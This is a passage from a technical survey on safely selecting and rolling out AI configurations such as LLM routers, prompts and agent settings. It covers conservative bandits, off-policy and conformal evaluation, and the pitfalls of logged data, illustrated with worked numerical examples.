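Conservative UCB learns about an option mainly from that option's own trials. This wastes data when the options are similar policies, such as two versions of an agent that choose the same tools with slightly different probabilities. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) uses off-policy evaluation so that data from one such policy can help evaluate another.

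Their algorithm, COPTIMIST, is for tasks with several steps. It runs one policy for a whole task, records every step and then decides which policy to run next:

1. It estimates the value of every possible policy by reweighting all recorded runs, including those from other policies.
2. It picks the policy with the highest upper bound.
3. It adds up the lower bounds of all policies run so far and of the new one.
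4. If the total is at least (1 − α) times what the baseline would have earned, the new policy runs. Otherwise the baseline does.

The weight of a recorded run is its probability under the new policy divided by its average probability under the policies that have run so far. COPTIMIST caps large weights, which adds some bias but makes the estimate more stable. Suppose the recorded runs come from an agent that chose between two search tools with equal probability at each of ten steps, and a new policy chooses the first tool 60% of the time. A run that used only the first tool gets a weight of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6, and one that used only the second gets 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.1.

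The two policies must therefore be similar enough to produce the same runs with reasonable probability. The proof assumes this for every policy the learner might choose. The assumption is plausible for gradual changes to a router or the probabilities of tool calls, but not for a switch to a different language model.

Under these assumptions, COPTIMIST satisfies the constraint with high probability, and the regret from baseline runs grows only logarithmically with the number of tasks. The experiments are small. In a grid world with twelve cells, COPTIMIST and an earlier method that models the whole environment both satisfied the constraint, but the earlier method had lower regret. In a simulated car task that the earlier method can't handle, COPTIMIST learned almost as well as its unconstrained version. However, Daoudi and colleagues had to cap the confidence margins by hand in the car task,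 because the full margins made the algorithm so conservative that it needed more than 5,000 iterations.

They also outline a version for neural networks, which replaces the weights with learned predictions of each policy's value and measures uncertainty by how much several predictors disagree. This version has no complete guarantee, and in harder simulations the predictions were so optimistic that they had to tighten the constraint artificially. An operator who combines a conservative bandit with learned value estimates should expect the same problem, because an overestimate makes a policy look attractive and also makes the budget look large enough to run it.

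### When nobody sees what the baseline would have done

All these budgets compare averages. Some operators instead want to know whether the baseline would have done better on each decision. They can't tell directly from the log, because only one configuration handled each request.

In *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026) estimate the missing outcome, the one the baseline would have had. Bayesian optimization searches for good settings, such as a temperature or a threshold, with a statistical model that predicts the results of untried values. Their safety rule requires the observed outcome to be no more than a tolerance ω below the baseline outcome. The operator also chooses α, the share of steps in which the method may break this rule.

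The method trains a predictor of the baseline's outcome on one part of the log and measures its errors on another part. It then adds a margin to the prediction that covers 99% of those errors, a technique called conformal prediction. The new outcome has to come within ω of this upper bound. Because the bound can fail 1% of the time, the method targets a violation rate of about 4% when the operator allows 5%.

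Avery and colleagues tested this method on a chemical reaction simulator and on film ratings. It kept violations below the allowed rate but was more cautious than necessary, since only a few of the violations it flagged were real. Ordinary Bayesian optimization produced far more violations than allowed. The guarantee requires the operator to correct for any difference between the logged cases and the new ones, and it weakens as the correction gets less accurate. If conditions drift, the method uses the baseline at every other step to keep its error measurements current.

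The rule limits how often a decision is worse than the baseline, but not how much worse it can be. A 5% violation rate allows 500 such decisions in 10,000, whether each is slightly or disastrously worse. A conservative bandit instead limits the total loss.

The method also works poorly when each outcome is either "solved" or "not solved". The baseline solves 80% of requests, so the 99% upper bound on a single outcome is always "solved", and every failure of the new model counts as a violation. Grouping requests into batches of 100 helps only a little. The baseline's upper bound is then about 89%, so with a tolerance of 5 points a batch has to reach about 84%. The new model averages 85%, but around four in ten of its batches would fall below that level by chance. The method would keep returning to the baseline even though the new model is better. It is better suited to outcomes that the operator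 can predict accurately for each case, such as cost or response time.

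## Results on choosing models, prompts and agent settings

Most experiments on choosing AI configurations concern model routing, which means sending each request to one of several language models. Almost all are simulations in which the experimenters run every model on every benchmark question, grade all the answers, and then show the learning algorithm only the grade of the model it picked. No customer reacts to an answer, so a bad choice harms nobody. The models are also older than those now in service, so the differences between learning methods are more informative than the scores.

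### What a router learns from partial feedback

*Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces BaRP, a small neural network that takes a request and the operator's weights for quality and cost, then gives each model a probability. During training, BaRP picks a model at random according to these probabilities, and the reward is the weighted quality minus the weighted cost. Choices with above-average rewards become more likely. The operator can later change the quality and cost weights without retraining the network.

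The data came from RouterBench, a public table of models' scores and costs, and two question-answering datasets. After training on five tasks, BaRP averaged 73.6% on unseen questions from the same tasks, while always using the largest model gave 70.9%. Over those five tasks and three new ones, BaRP cost about a seventh as much per request. Its gain in quality is concentrated in two datasets:

| Tasks | Largest model | BaRP |
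|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (training task) | 29.2% | 43.0% |
| The other four training tasks, average | 81.3% | 81.2% |
| HotpotQA (new task) | 40.9% | 46.3% |
| The other two new tasks, average | 76.3% | 76.0% |

BaRP also beat two routers trained on the outcomes of all models, by 8 and 10 points on the training tasks. Complete outcomes include all the information in partial feedback, so BaRP's advantage must come from other differences between the routers.

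The simulation gave BaRP more feedback on each question than live use would. BaRP made 100 passes through the training questions and drew a model each time, so it could receive several models' results on the same question, which a live router can't. The reported scores cover only the trained router and exclude any losses during learning, which no performance floor limited.

A router can avoid some of that learning by starting from complete outcomes. Bao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *OrcaRouter*, describe their company's own product, which chooses among ten models. They first run all ten on a set of training questions and fit one regression per model to predict its reward. In service, the router can stay fixed or keep learning from the model it chose. The test used the 8,400 questions of RouterArena, a public benchmark whose score combines accuracy and cost:

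| Policy | Arena score |
|---|---|
| Always DeepSeek-chat, the best single model | 70.31 |
| Four bandits without an offline start | 69.81 to 70.74 |
| Submitted router | 72.08 |
| Same type of router, fitted to the test questions | 74.05 |
| Best model for every question | 80.72 |

Two of the four bandits that started without data averaged below DeepSeek-chat even after training, so an operator already using that model would have done better to keep it than to switch to either of them. The submitted router achieved about a sixth of the improvement that perfect choices would bring. It raised accuracy from 70.3% to 75.5%, but it also raised the cost per 1,000 questions from $0.10 to $1.00, so each additional correct answer cost about 1.7 cents.

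The offline start probably helped, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect because the submitted router also trained on an extra set of questions. The router didn't update during the test, so the test didn't measure the benefit of continued live learning.

Rewording a question also changed the router's choice of model in 16.7% of cases. Bao and colleagues reduced this rate to 2.4% by choosing the model with the better average whenever the top two predictions were within 0.02 of each other. This lowered the score by about 0.86 points, nearly half of the router's lead over DeepSeek-chat.

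Adding a conservative floor to OrcaRouter would require changing its reward, because Conservative UCB assumes that rewards are never below zero. OrcaRouter's reward is quality minus penalties for cost, delay and failures, and it can fall to −1.5 with the default weights.

### When most answers never get a grade

BaRP and the four bandits receive a grade for every answer they select. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* studies the more realistic case in which grading is expensive. Its algorithm uses a fixed interval, equal to the number of requests divided by the number of grades the budget allows. Whenever a model has handled that many requests since its last grade, the algorithm gets a grade for the past answer from that model that would reduce uncertainty the most, rather than for its latest answer.

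The experiment simulated 60,000 requests with six models, using answers that GPT-4 had already judged. The best model won on only 32% of prompts, so there was much to gain from routing. The table gives total regret, averaged over five runs:

| Times the learner asks for feedback | Chosen model, most informative past answer | Chosen model, latest answer | All six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,583 | 3,790 | 673 |
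| 5,000 | 2,296 | 3,021 | 214 |
| 20,000 | 1,568 | 2,091 | 74 |

Choosing which answers to grade helped more as the budget grew. With 5,000 grades on well-chosen answers, the learner had about the same regret as with 10,000 to 20,000 grades on the latest answers.

The last column matters more for an operator with few live trials. Grading all six models on 1,000 prompts takes 6,000 grades but led to less than half the regret of 20,000 grades given only to the model chosen for each prompt. This is partly because a learner with partial feedback has to send requests to models it is uncertain about. If a grader can stand in for the customer, running every configuration on a sample of requests is therefore a much more efficient way to learn than trying configurations live. The algorithm has no baseline guarantee, and it needs answers that someone can still grade later, which rules out asking the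 customer weeks afterwards.

### A ceiling on cost while a model gets worse

These routers have no limit on what they may lose while learning. Taberner-Miller (2026), in *ParetoBandit*, does enforce a limit, but on cost. The router chooses among three models, with scores from a language-model judge:

| Model | Average quality | Cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.793 | $0.03 |
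| Mistral-Large | 0.923 | $0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.932 | $15 |

For each request, ParetoBandit picks the model with the highest predicted quality plus an allowance for uncertainty, minus a penalty for cost. It then updates an adjustable part of the penalty:

new penalty = old penalty + 0.05 × (recent average cost / ceiling − 1)

The penalty, which stays between 0 and 5, rises while the router overspends and falls while it underspends. While the penalty is above zero, the router also excludes models whose price exceeds a moving limit.

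A conservative bandit checks its budget before a trial, whereas this controller reacts after the money is spent. This works for cost because the exact cost of each request is known immediately. Taberner-Miller gives no formal guarantee, but in the tests average spending never exceeded a binding ceiling by more than about 4%. A version that learned the same way but had no controller spent up to 5.5 times the ceiling.

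ParetoBandit starts from the three models' results on 8,374 training prompts, but counts them as only 1,164 observations. Old evidence then loses 0.3% of its weight with every request, so about 5% of that weight remains after 1,000 requests. This reduces the router's reliance on outdated logs, but also on old evidence that is still correct.

One test lowered Mistral's quality without warning in the second of three equal parts of a 1,824-request stream. Mistral's score fell to about 0.75 while its price stayed the same, making it worse on average than Llama, which costs an eighteenth as much. With a ceiling of $0.66 per 1,000 requests, the router reduced Mistral's share from 71% to 50%. After Mistral recovered, its share rose only to 54%, and average quality was 0.863, compared with 0.885 originally.

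The shares and prices imply that average quality during the bad period was about 0.78, a drop of 12%. Faster learning would have prevented little of this drop, because the best mixture without Mistral under the same ceiling, about 96% Llama and 4% Gemini, averages 0.80. A router without a ceiling moved more requests to Gemini and kept quality at 0.93, but its costs rose by 24%. A cost ceiling and a quality floor can therefore conflict, and an operator who wants both has to decide in advance which one to relax.

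Another test added a fourth model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, about which the router had no data. The router sent it 20 requests unconditionally and then treated it like the others. All 80 runs adopted Flash within about 142 requests when it was good and cheap, and every run rejected it when it was bad. Conservative UCB would be slower to allow those first 20 requests. For the support assistant, it requires 380 baseline requests to allow 20 trials of an option valued at zero.

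All these results come from a complete table of scores with artificial changes, so they don't include delayed or missing feedback. Taberner-Miller suggests reversing the controller in future work, so that it minimises cost while tracking quality against a floor. Such a controller would still react only after quality had dropped, and quality is a much noisier signal than cost.

### Limiting failures at the cheaper model

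Uddin and Bauer (2026), in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, offer another kind of guarantee. Their router chooses between Mixtral, a cheap model, and GPT-4, which costs about 24 times as much. Sending a question to Mixtral counts as a violation if Mixtral gets it wrong and GPT-4 would have got it right. The guarantee limits the violation rate among the questions that go to Mixtral:

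1. A logistic regression learns to predict from the question's text whether Mixtral is safe to use.
2. On separate calibration questions, the method computes an upper confidence bound on the violation rate for every possible threshold on that prediction.
3. It picks the lowest threshold whose bound is within the tolerance α.
4. Questions above the threshold go to Mixtral and the rest go to GPT-4.

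There are no live trials and no learning after calibration, but the operator needs both models' results on the training and calibration questions. Uddin and Bauer took these from RouterBench, set the error probability at 10% and tested one random split:

| | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated violation rate | 30% | 20% |
| Violation rate if Mixtral answers everything | 35.4% | 21.6% |
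| Share of questions sent to Mixtral | 36.7% | 90.3% |
| Violation rate among them | 28.0% | 19.1% |
| Violations as a share of all questions | 10% | 17% |
| Cost saving | 35% | 87% |

These tolerances are loose. On MMLU, 17% of all questions got a wrong answer when GPT-4 would have given the right one. The net loss is smaller, because Mixtral was right on some questions that GPT-4 got wrong. But a conservative constraint with α = 0.05 would allow a net loss of at most 5 points.

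A formula in the paper indicates how much stricter the operator could be. If π is the share of questions on which Mixtral is safe, the router must accept safe questions at a rate at least

C = (1 − π)(1 − α) / (πα)

times the rate at which it accepts unsafe ones. For MMLU with α = 20%, C is 1.1, which even a weak predictor can reach. With α = 5% it would be 5.2, and Uddin and Bauer regard anything above 2 as usually out of reach for a logistic regression. The router would then send few or no questions to Mixtral.

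They compared their method with the usual practice of tuning the threshold on validation data without a confidence margin. On GSM8K, the tuned threshold gave a violation rate of 31.7%, above the 30% target. They call this the key finding, but with about 670 test questions the standard error is 1.8 points, so the excess could easily be chance.

The guarantee also has a gap, because the confidence bound is valid for one threshold fixed in advance, but the method tries many and keeps the lowest that passes. A bad threshold can therefore pass by chance, as with SEA's repeated checks. Uddin and Bauer rely on the observation that violation rates fell almost steadily as the threshold rose, and they mention a stricter search that doesn't require this steady fall.

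### Fewer runs in an offline comparison

*Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) cites a cost of up to $2,829 for a single evaluation on GAIA, a benchmark for agents. The paper's method, PULSE, reduces such costs by using a bandit to choose which model to run next. A poor choice wastes computing time but doesn't affect customers, so the bandit needs no safety floor.

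PULSE treats the results as a table with a row for each model and a column for each question. Most cells are empty. Models tend to fail on similar questions, so a few numbers per model and per question are enough to predict the missing cells roughly. This is the low-rank factorisation of the title. For each newly graded answer, PULSE estimates the model's accuracy over all n questions as

(1/n) · [known scores + λ · predicted scores + u · (new score − λ · its prediction)]

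Here u is the number of questions the model hadn't yet answered, and the two sums cover the answered and unanswered questions. The last term corrects errors in the predictions, as in the doubly robust estimate. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, reduces the influence of poor predictions. With the best λ, using the predictions multiplies the variance by at most 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between predictions and true scores.

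In tests on stored results for thousands of models, PULSE needed up to 46% fewer runs than an ordinary bandit to find the best model with 95% probability. A third method, which filled in missing results with predictions and treated the predictions as real results, did worse at every budget than the other methods, including the one that used no predictions. The direct method described earlier in this report was unreliable for the same reason.

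The same calculation could compare prompts or agent settings, with one row for each. But PULSE learned about the questions from more than two thousand models, the older half of the set. An operator with five configurations and private requests has no such history, so the saving would probably be much smaller.

### Replaying and releasing agent settings

Replay is harder for agents because a new prompt can change the order of their actions. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) gives the example of an insurance-style agent that normally reads a submission and then the policy. If a new prompt reverses the two reads, a replay that returns recorded responses in their original order gives the agent the wrong document, and the agent fails the test for a reason unrelated to its quality. The remedy is a simulated tool that looks up each response by the content of the call and the state of the session.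 The tool still needs a suitable response for calls that the old agent never made.

A changed setting may also have no effect on what the agent does. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a benchmark of about 200 trials in which the agent was allowed to delegate work to subagents but never did, so the results contained no evidence about delegation. In another experiment, with 17 runs, new introductory instructions changed which tools the agent used, but the average score stayed at 4.0. An operator comparing agent settings should record what each agent did as well as its setting.

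Jarmak proposes a staged path for new policies that assign work to coding agents:

1. Replay recorded work, in its original order of arrival, under the old policy, the new one and some simple alternatives.
2. Repeat the comparison on a later period that played no part in the design.
3. Run the new policy in shadow mode.
4. Give it one project or one group of workers.
5. Extend its authority within fixed limits, and only then to all work.

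*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines shadow mode for network control as recording what a new policy would have done while the existing controller still acts. For the support assistant, a candidate could answer every current request in the background while customers see only the baseline's answers. Unlike replay, this uses today's requests and data, but it doesn't show how customers would react to the candidate's answers.

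The log for the first step has to include arrival times, priorities, available workers, durations, outcomes and review verdicts. Jarmak replayed eleven weeks of such records and found that a weighted index of four features came within 0.1% of sorting work by priority, which saved the effort of building the more complicated policy. This is one person's experience with one fleet, and Jarmak presents the method as an idea borrowed from other fields, without a controlled test on agents.

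For routers that learn on live work, the same book recommends a fixed exploration budget, a stop rule based on routing errors, and a static routing table as the fallback. It also recommends excluding high-consequence work from exploration. These rules resemble a conservative bandit with a baseline, but they don't include a formula for the maximum budget, which a conservative constraint could supply. The constraint wouldn't replace the exclusion, because a floor on total reward doesn't distinguish a failed refund from a failed greeting.

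### Certifying generated policies by replay

None of the studies in this section combines a conservative constraint, off-policy evaluation and live selection of AI configurations. The closest is *InvEvolve* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), where the options are programs for ordering stock, all written by the same language model.

At each update, the operator names a trusted ordering rule as the reference. The system then works as follows:

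1. It replays recent demand under a set of standard rules and the rule last in use, and compares their costs with the reference.
2. The best rule that passes a confidence-based safety check becomes the current champion. If none passes, the reference does.
3. The language model writes new rules as readable code, up to a fixed number, and the system evaluates them on the same history.
4. The selected rule runs until the next update.

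This works like a deployment gate with a baseline to fall back on, but it has no running budget that could withdraw a rule between updates.

Replay is much more informative for stock ordering than for a support assistant. Huang and colleagues assume that the record contains the full demand, including sales lost when stock ran out. The system can then calculate what any ordering rule would have cost, as long as the shop's orders don't affect what customers want. A support customer's next message, by contrast, depends on the assistant's last answer.

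The guarantee holds only if gains in replay carry over to future demand, the confidence intervals stay valid during the search, and the search reaches good rules often enough. Keeping the intervals valid is difficult because the system compares many candidates on the same history. Gains in replay may not carry over when demand changes, which is the situation the method is meant for.

InvEvolve's win rate against five standard ordering rules was 83% on synthetic data and 67% on real retail data, so it did worse in a third of the comparisons on real data. A win rate doesn't show how large the losses were, which an operator would need to know to set a floor.

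## When the logs cannot support the estimate

A support assistant's log, unlike a shop's full record of demand, contains only one outcome per request, so an estimate for another configuration depends on how the system made its choices when the log was recorded. If those choices were flawed, the estimate can be far off and still have a narrow confidence interval. A conservative bandit that starts from such an estimate will then take more risk than its safety budget allows.

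### Configurations missing from the log

Suppose 10% of the support assistant's requests include a screenshot. The baseline solves 44% of these and 84% of the rest, for its usual overall rate of 80%. A proposed router would send the screenshots to a vision model that nobody has used yet and leave the rest to the baseline. The log has outcomes for 90% of the router's choices, which contribute 0.9 × 84 = 75.6 percentage points to its solve rate. The vision model could add from 0 to 10 points, so the router's true solve rate is between 75.6% and 85.6%.

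IPS returns 75.6%, because it counts the missing outcomes as zero. The direct method fills the gap with a prediction. If its reward model predicts 80% for the vision model because that is the average in the log, the estimate is 83.6%, and eight points of it come from that guess. The doubly robust estimate is also 83.6%, because it corrects predictions with matched rounds and the vision model has none. More data wouldn't help. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) proves that two situations can produce identical logs and still differ in the value of the unlogged choice.

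Counting missing outcomes as zero is cautious only if zero is the worst possible reward. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) gives an example with rewards between −1 and 0, where a good policy earns −0.1 per request and a bad one earns −0.7. If 60% of the bad policy's choices are actions missing from the log, and each earns −1, IPS misses a loss of 0.6 and estimates the bad policy's reward at −0.1, the same as the good policy's. Selecting a policy by IPS can therefore pick the bad one even with an infinite log. OrcaRouter's reward, which can fall to −1.5, would have the same problem.

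The average IPS weight can be used to estimate the share of the candidate's choices that the log could never contain. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that this share equals 1 minus the weight's expected value. For the vision router, the average weight is about 0.9, so about 10% of its choices have no support.

Three possible responses to unlogged choices are to forbid them, predict their rewards, or cap their share of a policy's choices. In tests on image classification and credit-card data, forbidding them did poorly, probably because the best option was often among them. Predicting their rewards worked well as part of a doubly robust estimate, but much less well when the reward model saw only some of the features. The cap did well on both datasets and needs no reward model, but it only limits the possible error and doesn't remove it.

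An operator can also work with the range. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey, argues that a range is the correct answer when support is missing, not a sign of a weak method. A range can be quite informative. For example, the vision router meets the 76% floor if the vision model solves at least 4% of screenshot requests, and two solved requests in the first three live trials would be strong evidence that it does.

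*Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) extends this to choices that appear very rarely in the log. It estimates the effect where there is enough data and assumes the worst elsewhere. Suppose a candidate is six points better than the baseline on 95% of requests, but there is almost no data on the other 5%. If the baseline solves 80% of those, the candidate is at least 0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 80 = 1.7 points better overall, even if it solves none of them. Dropping the 5% would give a more precise estimate, but for a different set of requests. *DOLCE* (2025) also describes this problem.

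Sometimes the operator needs only the difference between two policies. Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints*, a working paper without peer review, shows that unlogged choices cancel if both policies make them. Suppose an old log predates a translation model that both the current router and the proposed one use for the same requests. The log can't give either router's solve rate, but it can show which is better. The width of the remaining range is

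(highest reward − lowest reward) × average of Σ |π(a) − π₀(a)| over unlogged options a

where π is the candidate policy and π₀ the baseline. For the vision router this is 1 × 0.1, the ten points found above.

Li tested this on public tool-calling questions, with rewards of 1 for the right tool, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to act. The comparison between a learned selector and a keyword-matching baseline had an average range of 0.13. Making the selector decline whenever its tool was missing from the log widened the range to 0.21, because this also changed cases in which both policies had chosen the same tool. Switching to the baseline's choice only where the policies disagreed and support was missing reduced the range to zero in all five runs. Sampling error remained, and Li's confidence bounds didn't justify an upgrade in any of the 15 runs on these questions.

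Support can also exist in theory and be absent in practice. If the log sends 1% of requests to a candidate and a type of request turns up 100 times, there is a 37% chance that the candidate handled none of them. The doubly robust estimate for that type is then pure prediction. A useful measure of how thin the data are is the effective sample size:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

In the earlier example of uneven logging, a candidate handled about 450 account questions and 50 technical ones. The formula gives 180, so those 500 rounds are roughly as informative as 180 equally weighted ones.

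Re-running logged requests through a new configuration solves the problem of missing support when the score depends only on the answer, but not when it depends on how the customer reacts. For example, the vision model can process last month's screenshots, but nobody knows whether those customers would have written again after reading its answers.

Li also used re-execution to check the estimators, with eleven simulated business tools whose databases were reset for every run. With a linear reward model, the direct method had an average error of 0.014 and the doubly robust estimate had one of 0.027. When conditions had changed since the reward model was trained, the direct method's error was 0.095 and the doubly robust estimate's was 0.023. Neither method was always more accurate, so an operator who can re-execute a sample should check which estimate is closer to the re-executed results.

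### Wrong probabilities and hidden reasons

In an earlier example, the log recorded a propensity of 5% when the true one was 4%, and IPS estimated 64% for a candidate that solves 80%. This error also shows up in the average weight, which would be about 0.8 instead of 1, while chance typically moves it by only 0.04 in 10,000 requests. The self-normalised form cancels the error and returns 80% only if the error is the same for every request. If timeouts are more common on hard requests, the candidate's matched rounds contain too many easy ones, and its estimate is too high.

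Another mistake is to record a router's confidence as a propensity. A router might give the new model a score of 0.7 and then always pick the configuration with the highest score. The true propensity is 1 for that choice and 0 for all others, so the log has no support for the others. The operator can detect this by grouping requests by the recorded probability of the new model. The new model should have handled about 70% of the requests with a recorded probability of 0.7, not all of them.

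If nobody recorded the propensities, the operator can estimate them from the features in the log. This works only if those features include everything that influenced the choice. Suppose 20% of requests are hard, and support staff send half of the hard requests but only 5% of the easy ones to the new model. The new model is five points better on both types:

| | Easy requests solved | Hard requests solved | All logged requests |
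|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6,840 of 7,600 (90%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 84% |
| New model | 380 of 400 (95%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 59% |

The new model looks 25 points worse because most of its requests were hard. If the log records difficulty, the operator can weight the easy requests by 1/0.05 = 20 and the hard ones by 1/0.5 = 2, which gives the correct 85%.

If the log doesn't record difficulty, the operator knows only that the new model handled 14% of requests. Weighting each of those requests by 1/0.14 gives 59% again. This problem is called hidden confounding. The average weight is exactly 1 here, so it doesn't reveal the problem. A doubly robust estimate doesn't help either, because its reward model and its propensities both leave out difficulty. Waudby-Smith and colleagues list exchangeability among the usual conditions for interpreting such estimates causally. It means that,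 given the recorded context, the choice of model was unrelated to how the request would have turned out. The bounds for missing support described above need this condition too.

In this example, the operator would wrongly discard a good model. The opposite error, accepting a bad model, could push performance below the floor. Suppose a candidate is ten points worse than the baseline on both types of request, so it solves 70% overall, and staff give it half of the easy requests but only 5% of the hard ones. It then solves 79% of its logged requests, while the baseline solves 74% of its own. With 4,100 records, the candidate's lower bound would be above 77%, so Conservative UCB would count every live trial as adding to the safety budget, although each one subtracts 0.06.

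A warning sign is that the configurations received noticeably different requests, such as longer messages or more repeat contacts. But similar requests don't rule out hidden differences. The best remedy is a small number of randomised trials. Fifty random requests would give an estimate of about 85% for the new model, with a standard error of five points, which would show that a logged estimate of 59% was clearly wrong. If the score depends only on the answer, rerunning both configurations on the same random sample works as well.

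### The best of many candidates

Suppose an operator compares 100 prompts that all solve exactly 80% of requests, and each has 500 logged trials. The standard error of each solve rate is 1.8 points. The highest of 100 such estimates is on average 2.5 standard errors too high, so the winning prompt appears to solve about 84.5%. This 4.5-point error is almost the same as the new model's real advantage over the baseline. With IPS, the standard error is 3.9 points, so the winner would appear to solve about 90%.

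An ordinary significance test doesn't prevent this. If each prompt has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a test for "better than 80%", the chance that at least one passes is 99.4%. The winner's lead is suspect if it is no larger than luck would produce, about 1.5 standard errors for 10 equally good candidates, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000.

The remedies described for deployment gates work here too. The operator can test the winner on separate records or apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error probability by the number of candidates. With 100 candidate prompts, the correction widens the margin below each estimate from 2.9 to 5.9 points.

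An automated search makes the problem worse because it favors high estimates. Saito and Nomura (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even Be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning*, simulated a search over 1,000 settings of a learning method. For each setting, they trained a policy on 1,000 records and used IPS to estimate its value on 1,000 validation records. The search started with the logging policy and switched whenever a new policy had a higher estimate than the current one.

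The validation estimates rose steadily in all their tests. When the logging policy was moderately good, true performance hardly changed. When it was nearly optimal, the selected policy was much worse than the logging policy, even though the estimate showed a large improvement. In that case, random search did better than a popular adaptive method. The adaptive method was better at finding high estimates, but more of them were overestimates.

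The correction, CIR-HPO, ranks policies by a lower confidence bound instead of the estimate and mixes each policy with the logging policy. The logging policy's share grows if that policy keeps beating the candidates in significance tests. With the nearly optimal logging policy, CIR-HPO prevented the large drop in performance. The mixing improved the final result by 23.6%, while the lower bound improved it by only 1.6%. When the logging policy chose at random, CIR-HPO still found a much better policy but needed more trials. Its lower bounds don't account for the number of settings, so the winner must still be checked on fresh records before it passes a deployment gate.

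Setting records aside is expensive when the differences are small. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, developed a method that chooses a policy and tests it on the same records with a valid guarantee. SNPL takes a fixed list of candidates and a set of guardrails, which are outcomes that must not get much worse than under the baseline:

1. It computes a lower bound for each candidate on every guardrail and takes the worst one.
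2. It adds random noise to this result and to the threshold of zero, and keeps the candidate if it still passes. It stops once it has kept a fixed number of candidates.
3. It recomputes the bounds for the candidates it kept, without noise but at a stricter error level.
4. Among those that pass, it picks the one with the best estimated main outcome. If none passes, it returns the baseline.

The noise limits how much any single record can influence which candidates are kept, so the selection can't depend heavily on chance patterns in one dataset. A small correction to the error level is therefore enough. With the settings in the experiments, this correction lowers the error level from 10% to about 8%. SNPL then needs bounds for only 10 candidates instead of almost 3,000, which makes the main part of the margin about 28% narrower than with the Bonferroni correction.

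Cho and colleagues tested SNPL on data from a technology company that wanted to choose which users to text. The policy had to increase user retention and could raise the cost by at most 50%. There were 2,949 candidate policies and about 13,000 records for the test. With 12,000 records and bounds valid at any sample size, SNPL found an acceptable policy in 99% of runs, compared with 34% for the best alternative. SNPL never approved a policy that broke a guardrail.

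SNPL's advantage depends on weak signals and long lists of candidates, so an operator with five configurations has little reason to use it. In a synthetic test with clearer differences and 2,500 candidates, SNPL found a policy in 20% of runs, compared with 54% for the Bonferroni correction and 51% for the best version of data splitting. SNPL also assumes known propensities and doesn't create the candidates. The company built its list from other records, which made up most of a dataset of 1.2 million.

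The same experiments show the danger of setting aside too few records for the test. One version of data splitting used 75% of the data for selection, which left at most 125 records for the test when the total was 500 or fewer. When this version used bounds that are valid only for large samples, up to 44% of the policies it approved broke a guardrail, although the target was 10%.

### Logs from a system that was learning

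A bandit gives more trials to configurations that have done well so far, and this distorts their averages. Suppose a configuration solves 80% of requests, and the bandit gives it a second trial only if the first succeeds. Its recorded average is 0% with probability 0.2, 50% with probability 0.16 and 100% with probability 0.64, so the expected average is 72%, below the true 80%. The average is biased downward because the bandit stops testing after an early failure and never collects the later results that could offset it, whereas an early success leads to more trials that can lower the average.

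*Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) shows the same effect in a much milder case. Two identical options each get 50% of the trials in the first half of the experiment. In the second half, the option with the higher average gets 90%. Even with a million trials, the ordinary average of each option is too low in expectation.

Logs that underestimate performance, as these do, don't endanger the floor, but they can lead the operator to discard a good option that had an unlucky start. Picking the option with the highest average also introduces the upward bias described in the previous section, and the two errors don't reliably cancel.

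IPS with the recorded probabilities removes the downward bias. But it weights an option's later records by 1/0.9, or about 1.1, if the option was ahead halfway through, and by 1/0.1, or 10, if it was behind. In Hadad and colleagues' example, the estimate's spread is almost twice as large when the option was behind. Over many experiments, the estimates therefore follow a mixture of a narrow and a wide distribution. A standard 95% interval assumes a single bell curve, so its actual error rate can differ from 5%.

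Hadad and colleagues correct this with adaptive weighting. They compute a doubly robust score for each record, then average the scores using a second set of weights that are smaller where the option had a low probability. For example, if these weights are proportional to the square root of the probability, every record contributes about the same variance. With suitable weights, standard confidence intervals are valid again for long logs, even if the probabilities never converge.

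The method works only if the probability of choosing each option is known and above zero, and if the options' performance doesn't change. It also doesn't work for an option that the bandit soon abandoned, because the effective sample size has to keep growing. Even when these conditions are met, the estimate can have a small bias in short logs.

In more recent work, the key condition for relying on ordinary intervals is stability, which means that each option receives nearly the same number of trials from one run to the next. According to *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (2025), standard UCB and Thompson sampling are stable if there is a single best option, but algorithms with the best worst-case regret can be unstable. When two options are equally good, a bandit may settle on either one early by chance, so the number of trials each receives can vary widely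 between runs. Ties and near-ties are common among AI configurations, such as two versions of a prompt.

*Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026) notes that confidence intervals can be too narrow after an unstable bandit run. *Avoiding the Price of Adaptivity* (2025) explains that, without stability, valid intervals in a linear model must be wider by a factor of order √(d log T), where d is the number of features and T the number of rounds. For 10 features and 10,000 rounds, this factor is almost 10, ignoring constants. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) instead changes the bandit so that ordinary intervals are valid afterwards. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) calculates the size of the remaining bias for stable algorithms.

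If an existing log came from Conservative UCB, the operator can't use IPS but can reuse the algorithm's own confidence intervals. Thompson sampling chooses at random, so an operator who can calculate the probability of each choice can apply the confidence sequences of Waudby-Smith and colleagues to its logs.

### Checks before a logged bound replaces zero

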